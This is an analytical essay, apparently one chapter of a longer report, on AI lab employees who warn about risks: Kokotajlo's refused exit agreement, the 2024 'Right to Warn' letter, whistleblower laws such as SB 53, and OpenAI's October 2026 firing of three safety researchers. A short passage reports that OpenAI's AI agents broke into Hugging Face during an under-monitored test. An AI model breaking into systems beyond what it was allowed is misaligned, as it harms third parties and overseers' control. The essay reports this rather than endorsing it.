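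The value of his units also depends on the date. A tender offer completed that February had valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). If his $1.7 million reflected that price, and his units had risen in line with the company's valuation, they would have been worth about $3.1 million at the $157 billion valuation of October 2024 and nearly $10 million at the $500 billion valuation reported by Clark (2025) in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. The true figures would be lower, because OpenAI issued new equity in the meantime and each old unit became a smaller share of the company.

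It is harder to tell how much Kokotajlo thought he was losing in April 2024. He put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027 at 50 per cent, and anyone who believed that would probably have expected OpenAI's value to soar, which makes the sacrifice larger than $1.7 million. But he also thought catastrophe was more likely than not, which would make it smaller.

I doubt that the fear of catastrophe reduced the price much, because he could have hoped to sell quite soon.

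OpenAI had held three rounds of tender offers since 2021, according to CNBC (2024). Former staff usually had to wait some months longer than current staff to sell and, in at least two of the offers, could sell no more than $2 million each. Kokotajlo's $1.7 million holding was under that limit, so if he had signed, he could reasonably have expected to sell everything within a year or two and spend the money well before the disaster he feared.

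### How OpenAI withdrew the threat

Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May 2024. OpenAI told her that it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. Several former employees said this would be a big policy change. When Piper asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality".

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.

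The claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but it proves little, because the company had no need to carry out its threat if everyone who left signed. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of no one before Kokotajlo who had left without signing. Even his refusal may not have forced OpenAI to decide whether to take his equity. If he left in April, his 60 days to sign ran until 31 May at the earliest, and OpenAI backed down on 23 May.

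Altman's apology also raised a problem with the agreements others had signed. A contract normally requires each side to give something. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong user whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked what departing employees had received for their silence if their equity had been safe all along.

On 22 May Vox published the documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days if he wanted to keep his vested units. Altman had signed the partnership's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the powers to cancel units and block sales. Kwon told staff that the provision went back to 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. That would have been around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign, though neither Kwon nor Altman publicly connected the two.

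Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the terms. Mowshowitz concedes that chief executives sign plenty of documents they haven't read, but he still didn't believe Altman's denial, because terms this harsh are rare and lawyers seldom add them unasked. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, so he had an interest in the matter too. The documents are better evidence than either man's word, but they don't show what Altman knew.

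OpenAI reversed its position in a memo to former employees on 23 May. It wrote that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses, except in agreements where the company had promised not to criticise the employee either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Few of them confirmed publicly that they had been released, so outsiders still couldn't tell who was choosing to stay silent.

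William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. In June he told the New York Times that he hadn't signed up for an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards. This change suggests that the exit agreement had kept him quiet. He may have had other reasons to wait, but his earlier silence clearly didn't mean he was content.

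The threat about tender offers remained after the threat of cancellation ended, and former staff were still worried about it in mid-June. Later that month, OpenAI announced that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, CNBC reported.

### What became of the units

Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his vested equity, according to his Wikipedia entry. Published accounts don't establish whether he has since sold the units or given them away. He may have been able to sell in SoftBank's December 2024 offer, since he had joined in 2022 and his oldest units could have met its two-year requirement.

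If Kokotajlo still holds his OpenAI equity, he will be richer if the company he criticises prospers. If he sold it, he may have made much more than $1.7 million. Neither would make his warnings insincere. In early May 2024 it was fair to say that he "gave up" the money, but he has since got it back, or at least the right to it, so "risked" is now more accurate.

### Whether the reversal weakens the signal

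Kokotajlo couldn't have known that Vox would publish the terms, that staff would protest, or that OpenAI would back down within a week. If he believed in April that the loss was real, the company's reversal in May doesn't make him less sincere.

Kokotajlo probably thought he could really lose his equity. He may have suspected that OpenAI was bluffing or that a court would give him his units back, and other LessWrong users thought the company would probably lose such a case. But even if he saw only a one-in-five chance of losing the equity for good, his expected loss would have been $340,000, more than everything else his family owned. It would have been small only if he was nearly certain that the threat was empty, and his phrase "the equity I gave up" suggests that he wasn't.

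There are two small reservations. Nobody has independent evidence of what he expected, so this relies on comments he made to a sympathetic audience. He could also, in principle, still have changed his mind because the 60 days hadn't run out, although that would have been embarrassing after he had told a forum of his peers that the money was gone.

Since 23 May 2024, people leaving OpenAI have been able to refuse a non-disparagement clause without risking their vested units, so refusing is no longer strong evidence of honesty. Signing before then wasn't strong evidence of dishonesty either, since plenty of people worried about AI must have signed because of the deadline and the sum involved. Besides Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, is one of the very few people known to have refused.

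Kokotajlo said that OpenAI made departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company, and OpenAI's own documents confirmed this. He was sincere, and he needed no special judgement to make the claim because he had received the papers himself. The documents don't similarly support his wider charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. They show that the company was willing to silence its critics, which is a reason to listen to those critics but doesn't establish that they were right about the technology.

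### The platform he gained

A sceptic could say that refusing to sign helped Kokotajlo's career. He was a little-known researcher in April 2024. By the end of the summer he had been the central figure in a New York Times report, appeared on the newspaper's podcast and helped organise an open letter on whistleblowing. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. TIME's profile of him opens with his resignation and the $2 million.

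His refusal also had value among people who worry about AI. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leadership or policy jobs in AI safety. Another objected that ordinary confidentiality agreements are harmless, but agreed that secret promises not to criticise are a serious problem. If such views were common, signing would have damaged Kokotajlo's later career, and on balance he lost less by refusing than the value of his equity.

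An insincere person would make the same choice only if the sum were much smaller than $1.7 million. Suppose that fame and a clean reputation could get such a person a job paying $100,000 a year more than he would otherwise earn. He would need 17 years to make up the $1.7 million, and nobody could have promised him that level of fame in April. Former OpenAI researchers can also earn very good money elsewhere in the industry, so leaving it to run a nonprofit looks like a poor way to get rich.

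His behaviour at the time also doesn't fit well with a plan to sell his story. He disclosed the size of the loss in a comment thread, in reply to a question, and said that publicity frightened him. His modesty could have been an act, but someone with that plan would at least have decided beforehand what his story was.

The platform Kokotajlo gained is weak evidence about his sincerity, because a sincere warner would also want an audience. There is little point in giving up money for the freedom to criticise and then not using it. In August 2024, for example, he said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on OpenAI's long-term risks had left within months, as *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported. Saying so could have breached the exit agreement if he had signed it.

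In 2024 Kokotajlo was giving up money for the right to speak. He now leads an organisation that depends on people taking rapid AI progress seriously, and he has a reputation to protect for having predicted it. His refusal doesn't show how well he has resisted those pressures in what he has said since. His confidentiality agreement also limited the evidence he could offer. He said on the podcast that it made giving details of what was going wrong at OpenAI "tricky".

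### Paying people who refuse

The commenter simeon_c proposed rewarding Kokotajlo to influence whoever left next. He thought repaying the whole loss might be too much for donors, but repaying a substantial part would set a precedent and make it easier for future safety researchers to refuse to sign. Another commenter pointed out that those researchers might be less willing than Kokotajlo to make such a sacrifice, so the scheme could be worthwhile even if Kokotajlo's sacrifice had been a mistake.

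Compensating people who refuse to sign would make refusal weaker evidence of sincerity. An insincere leaver who expects $1 million worth of attention and job offers from becoming a public critic won't give up $1.7 million for that. If a fund repays half, refusing costs him $850,000 and he gains $150,000 overall. The fund would free some frightened, honest people to speak, but it would also make them harder for the public to tell from opportunists. That is probably worthwhile for claims about a company's conduct, which others can check, but less so for forecasts.

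Kokotajlo had already refused to sign when the offer came, and nothing suggests he had counted on it, so none of this affects the evidence about him.

Another proposal was to fund a lawsuit. Its supporter argued that a court would probably stop OpenAI from taking vested equity, and that one win would protect every former employee, including those who never heard about a compensation fund. A win would also prevent OpenAI from keeping the confiscated units while donors covered the loss. But suing a rich company would be expensive and might fail. Habryka thought a legal fund was a slightly better use of money than a compensation fund, though he considered both worthwhile. At least two people said they were interested in donating.

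OpenAI's memo arrived before either idea had got far. Kokotajlo still had his units, so donors had no loss to repay. Former employees no longer needed a court ruling that their vested equity was safe, because OpenAI had promised this in writing. However, the partnership documents that Vox had published still gave OpenAI wide discretion over who could sell their equity.

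## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the case for removing penalties

OpenAI's May 2024 memo protected Kokotajlo's units but did not bind other companies. On 4 June, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked all companies building advanced AI to stop punishing people who criticise them over risks. If companies agreed, the public would probably hear more warnings, but each would be weaker evidence that the person giving it was sincere.

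### Who signed

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic, was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees.

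Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who together won computer science's highest award, endorsed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Newsday noted that all three had already warned about AI's risks. They could judge whether the request was reasonable, but they had not worked at OpenAI and couldn't confirm what its staff had seen.

Several accounts misdescribed the signatories. DailyAI's *Former OpenAI employees publish ‘Right to Warn’ open letter* described them all as former OpenAI staff in its headline, as did Hammond in *The Open Letter*, a critical response from Northwestern University. This leaves out the two people from DeepMind and, more importantly, the four who still worked at OpenAI. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote in a letter to Altman that the signatories had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words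 aren't in the open letter. Kokotajlo had written them to his own team when he resigned, and Warren and Trahan attributed them to the whole group.

### The four principles

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and dangers that they have little or no duty to share. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. In a public statement, Hilton gave the example of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on testing its models for dangerous abilities. An employee who found that the company had broken it might have nobody to tell except the company.

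The four principles cover different kinds of information, which Saunders explains with invented examples in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He uses "confidential information" to mean anything about a company that isn't public. Trade secrets are confidential information that would help a competitor copy the company's technology.

Under the first principle, a company would promise not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" would also cover exclusion from tender offers, which Saunders complained OpenAI still hadn't ruled out. The principle protects only opinions and public facts, so a company could accept it without giving away secrets.

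Under the second principle, a company would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. Saunders wants each report to reach all three at once. As an example of a bad system, he describes a telephone line to a single board member, who can identify the caller and bury an embarrassing report.

The third principle would let employees take their concerns to the public as long as they protected trade secrets. It goes further than the first because it covers some confidential information. For example, managers might say openly within a company that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An ordinary confidentiality agreement could forbid employees from repeating this outside, even though doing so wouldn't help competitors.

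Under the fourth principle, the most contentious, companies would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, employees could go straight to the public.

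Suppose a researcher learns that a model due for release has failed an internal test of whether it helps with biological weapons. Under the fourth principle, she would first report this anonymously. In Saunders's example, the company then has 30 days to explain how it will deal with the concern. If she heard nothing, she could talk to a reporter, sharing as few confidential details as possible. Saunders says the researcher would be abusing the principle if she ignored a working process and posted a rant containing the company's intellectual property.

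Without such a promise, the researcher could lose her job and face a claim for damages. According to Hilton, the papers OpenAI staff signed when they joined had also put their vested equity at risk if they were fired for cause, which included breaking confidentiality. He gave OpenAI credit for withdrawing that threat.

Existing law may protect an employee who warns about AI more than the letter's signatories thought. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks aren't yet regulated. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, disagreed in part. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), about 45 states have public-policy exceptions that can protect employees who report a possible catastrophe to the authorities, even if nobody has broken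 a law. But an employee would need a court to agree that her concern was valid, and the exceptions may not protect her if she goes to a newspaper instead of the authorities.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline meets part of the second principle, but the company's reported statement mentioned no route to a regulator or an independent organisation. Employees who distrust the company's leaders may also not trust a hotline those leaders set up. OpenAI had already released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, which largely met the first principle, but its statement didn't commit it to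 the fourth.

Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters from employees achieve little without public support. She thought pressure on boards, or investors withholding money, might do more.

### How penalties hide worried employees

Penalties for speaking make it very hard to estimate how many of a warner's colleagues agree with him.

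Suppose 100 people leave a lab and two of them criticise it. If half of those who are worried speak up, about four of the 100 are worried. If a penalty is so severe that only one in 20 worried people speaks up, about 40 are worried.

| | No penalty: half of the worried speak | Penalty: one in 20 of the worried speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Public critics | 2 | 2 |
| Worried leavers implied | 4 | 40 |
| Worried people among the 98 who stay silent | 2 | 38 |

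A former employee who stays silent has a 2 per cent chance of being worried if there is no penalty for speaking out, and 39 per cent if there is one. People who take most former employees' silence as a sign of contentment are assuming that speaking out carried little penalty.

A penalty also makes the estimate less precise. When only one worried person in 20 speaks, luck has a large effect on how many critics the public hears. If only 20 leavers were worried, the public would have about a one-in-four chance of hearing two or more critics. If 80 were worried, the chance of hearing two or fewer would be almost as high. If half of the worried leavers spoke, the chance of hearing two or fewer would be only about one in seven, even with just eight worried leavers.

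Nobody knows what fraction of OpenAI's worried leavers were willing to speak, so none of this shows that there were 40 worried people there. A critic can arrive at any number of silent sympathisers by assuming a small enough fraction. But the uncertainty also harms responsible companies, because a lab with four worried leavers can't convincingly show that it doesn't have 40.

A penalty can keep people quiet even after a company withdraws it. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from his non-disparagement clause and wanted to say so publicly. He then realized he might still be barred from revealing that the clause had existed. He wrote to the company for permission, and it agreed. Afterwards he wondered whether other people were silent for the same reason.

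The people who speak despite a penalty also tend to be unusually alarmed, or rich enough to bear the loss. Removing the penalty should lead more moderately worried people to speak, and their estimates of the danger are probably closer to the average employee's.

### What free speech does to each warning

A penalty deters opportunists as well as honest people, so removing it can lower the share of critics who are sincere. Suppose 1,000 people leave a lab, 400 of them worried about AI and 600 not. With the penalty, 20 of the worried speak, and one person who isn't worried pretends to be, so about 95 per cent of the critics are sincere. Without the penalty, 200 of the worried speak, but 60 people who aren't worried join them for the attention, and the sincere share falls to about 77 per cent.

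The public now has less reason to trust any one critic, but it hears from ten times as many sincere people. If 30 of them describe the same skipped safety test, investigators can compare their accounts and ask for the records. The extra speakers are less helpful when they forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years, because they may all have read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues. In that case, 200 forecasts could contain little more information than 20.

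Penalties give the public better evidence that a warner is sincere, but only because some honest people lose their savings and many others stay quiet. Without penalties, a warner who wants to prove his sincerity can still do it in other ways, for example by giving his shares away.

### Confidential information and trust inside the labs

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the letter was well meant but a serious mistake. He agreed that whistleblower protections must exist in some form, but he objected to the fourth principle, which he said would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement. Some of what the labs know could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He would have preferred a narrow request about discussing risk without confidential material.

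He also worried that trust between safety researchers and everyone else would suffer. He said lab employees had always been free to voice concerns about AI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information private. If they reserved the right to reveal it, he thought, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

The charge of carte blanche is unfair to the final version of the fourth principle, since an employee would have to try an adequate process first. It is more accurate for the period before such a process exists, when an employee could go public immediately and would decide for herself whether the company's existing hotline was adequate. The third principle makes an exception for trade secrets, but the fourth includes only a request not to release confidential information "unnecessarily". Companies could end this period by setting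 up the process, and getting them to do so was much of the letter's purpose. Even so, the signatories could have excluded technical secrets from the fourth principle without much weakening the rest of their case.

Achiam's claim that staff were free to worry in public is also incomplete. OpenAI employees could talk about the risks of AI in general, but until the month before the letter, the company made departing employees promise never to criticise it.

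His fear about meetings is harder to answer. If colleagues start hiding things from safety researchers, the public may get more warnings, but from people who have seen less. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this needn't happen. She said colleagues had asked for her view of ethical problems before launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they wanted to hear about serious concerns and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that trust can survive when someone has the power to object inside the company, but it is weaker evidence about someone who might take an objection to a newspaper.

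### Contracts instead of dangers

Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for the safety of machine intelligence at Northwestern, expected the letter to describe the dangers of AI, but found that it was mostly about legal agreements. He was baffled that its signatories seemed more worried about a piece of paper than about harm to society. He wrote that if they believed in the dangers, they should describe them publicly, since they were clever people who could always write books if OpenAI took their money.

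The letter names the dangers in a single sentence, which runs from inequality and misinformation to losing control of AI systems and possibly human extinction, but it gives no new evidence for any of them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) made a similar complaint more sharply. The only specific charge it found from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times report was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin, but that explanation doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

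Hammond is less persuasive about the money. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, but very few of his colleagues were. A rule that lets ordinary, cautious people speak would be more useful than asking everyone else to be as brave, which would leave the public with the same two critics and the same uncertainty about the other 98.

Nanda helped the sceptics' case by saying he had nothing he wanted to warn about at DeepMind or Anthropic. He signed because he thought AI could threaten humanity's existence and that any lab trying to build AGI must earn the public's trust. He also wanted to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI. Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021, told the Associated Press that he hadn't been afraid to speak up internally. He said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the labs to accept more oversight.

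Such statements show that the 13 signatures aren't 13 reports of danger, but they don't weaken the request. People can support a right to warn without having seen any danger themselves, and those with no grievance are less likely to be suspected of wanting protection for themselves. Nanda's statement is weak evidence that DeepMind and Anthropic were behaving well, though, because he still worked for one of them and had good reasons not to accuse it.

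### What anonymity does to credibility

An anonymous warner can't become famous, win a prize or get a better job from the warning, so most of the usual reasons to suspect his motives don't apply. But he also risks much less, so he has little to lose by lying, and he may be tempted to lie if he holds a grudge against his manager.

Anonymity does more to keep the public from judging his competence. "Currently OpenAI" could describe someone who runs the tests for biological weapons or someone who recruits engineers, and the tester would be much better placed to know whether the company skipped one of those tests. Readers also can't look up his past predictions. If he later resigns and repeats the warning under his own name, they may count him as two people.

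These problems weaken the right-to-warn letter less than they would most anonymous warnings, because its argument doesn't depend on anything the six anonymous people claim to have seen. Their signatures mainly suggest that some OpenAI staff supported the principles and were afraid to say so openly. All four current employees hid their names, while five of the seven former ones gave theirs, as one would expect if current employees feared for their jobs. But the group is tiny, and anonymity also suited a letter about retaliation. The organisers didn't explain in the letter how they had confirmed where the anonymous signatories worked.

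Later letters dealt with that last problem more openly. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands concerning surveillance and autonomous weapons. The organisers verified signatures but let people stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signatories argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this worked only if employees didn't know where the others stood. When Engadget reported on the letter, more than 450 people had signed, about half of them anonymously. Such verification lets the public count worried employees without identifying them, but it doesn't reveal what each of them knows.

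People are less likely to sign anonymously when signing is safe. In July 2026, lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves an early copy of the list, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories, just under a quarter, are anonymous. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so their staff had little to fear from signing too. Achiam, Nanda and Ziegler signed by name, as did Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September.

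The wording also made signing easier. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could support preparing for a slowdown without wanting one now or endorsing any particular view of the danger. The list of signatures is therefore much better evidence of how many lab employees want the option of slowing down than of how many expect a catastrophe. Signing is also very weak evidence of courage, since refusing may have been more awkward for employees whose chief executive's name was near the top of the list.

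Saunders's version of the second principle offers a way to learn more from people who need to stay anonymous. The independent organisation would receive their reports in confidence and could question them, verify their jobs and ask for documents. It could then announce, without giving details, that it had received several serious concerns about a company and believed them. The public would have to trust the organisation's judgement, but would no longer have to decide on its own whether to believe an anonymous employee.

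## What speaking out has cost since the letter

By December 2026, OpenAI had largely met the letter's first demand, that companies stop punishing criticism. Laws in California and the European Union partly met the second, an anonymous way to report concerns. The third and fourth, which would let employees make confidential information public, had made almost no progress in the United States. Staff who spoke up could still lose their jobs, and three OpenAI safety researchers said that autumn that this had happened to them.

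### Criticism and vested equity

OpenAI told five senators in July 2024 that it had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees, according to a letter Warren and Trahan sent the following week (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). Altman then announced that the company had also removed the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, according to an article reposted by CapEdge.

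That same July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and forbids companies to impede people who want to report violations to it. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements did so in four ways:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
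- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already reforming, because they thought other AI companies would otherwise keep expecting employees to stay silent. The outcome of the complaint isn't public. Even if it had fully succeeded, it would have protected only people who report to the authorities, and most of the people whose warnings made the news have spoken to journalists or posted online.

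### Ways to report a concern

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024, two months before Vox exposed the exit agreement. The company's handbook forbids retaliation and says staff may report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted.

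Being free to report a problem is little use if managers ignore the report. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing, and the executives had replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cited the New York Times, so it is third-hand, but investigators could check it against the company's messages.

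California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, adds some legal protection for whistleblowers. A bill in Congress would add more, and the EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill at the last report, in November | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
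| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Security failures, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to deal with a specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
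| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act on it | Authorities, Congress and managers | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Remedy | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Depends on the country, but the employer must show that a dismissal had another cause |

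SB 53 protects a small group of employees. The group clearly includes someone who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but it probably wouldn't have included Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees outside the group still have California's older protection for reporting a breach of the law, but that doesn't help if the danger is legal.

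SB 53 does more for anonymous reporting. It requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and inform their directors of the reports at least every quarter. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a report, which Saunders worried could happen with hotlines.

The federal bill would fill the gap that the letter's signatories complained about by protecting employees who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if it broke no law. It would cover employees in any department.

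Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Its Republican sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress and seem keen to investigate technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

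Another proposal in Congress could weaken California's protection. A draft package of AI laws would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Trahan, one of its sponsors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive as employment law, but the package's sponsors would need to make that clear.

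The signatories also wanted an independent expert organisation to receive reports, but no law requires this. The closest thing is the access some labs give to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that OpenAI ran a similar pilot and that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. METR's evaluators may well hear about employees' worries, but their job is to assess the company's systems, and nothing guarantees that an employee who confides in them will keep her job.

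### Going to the public

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who gives a journalist confidential information, even if she leaves out every trade secret. The third demand therefore depends on company policy, and OpenAI's published commitments cover criticism and reports to the authorities. If managers tell staff in a private meeting that they plan to skip a safety test, an employee can report this to the attorney general if the danger is grave enough. But describing the meeting to a newspaper may break her confidentiality agreement.

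European law comes closest to the fourth demand. A worker who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if they take no appropriate action, normally within three months. She can go public at once if she has good reason to think the danger is imminent. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. But most lab researchers work in California, where a European directive is unlikely to protect their jobs.

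### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI didn't name them at first. They were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

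A month earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its investigators called in the three researchers and some other staff. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing on what OpenAI's employees had told him. They checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that some of the chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

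All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They also say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, and none in writing:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was reviewing the break-in with Greenblatt's help. He says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
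- Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping AI reasoning readable, but says he had permission to talk to him and had removed company secrets.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

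In a joint letter, the fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", meaning top executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described. It added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for work, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company didn't object to Wang's access to the email account itself.

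OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz concedes that an employer may have good legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct, but he also reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. The investigation began with a real leak, and investigators questioned other people too. If those people had the same contact with Greenblatt but had criticised the company less, the fact that they kept their jobs would be strong evidence of retaliation, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that was the case.

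The two explanations also overlap. Safety researchers who work with outside reviewers are more likely than most staff to raise concerns and to break a rule about sharing information. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with these reviewers. If the rules were unclear, OpenAI could have punished what it sincerely believed was a breach and still frightened others who do similar work. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

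OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning open to inspection and bringing in outside assessors. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. The company would be more convincing if it let METR see something embarrassing and promoted the employee who helped.

### What a dismissed employee still loses

None of these accounts mentions what happened to the three researchers' equity. Under OpenAI's 2024 promises, they should have kept whatever had vested. Before those promises, breaking confidentiality could have cost them their vested equity. They would normally have lost their unvested equity, which was probably most of the total. Korbak and Balesni joined no earlier than 2025, so on an ordinary four-year schedule, less than half of their original grants could have vested.

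If her lab dismissed the researcher with the $1.2 million grant after 15 months, she would keep $375,000 in shares that she might not be able to sell, and lose the other $825,000 along with her salary. The letter's first demand covered only vested benefits, so a company could honour it and still take away more than two-thirds of her grant by dismissing her.

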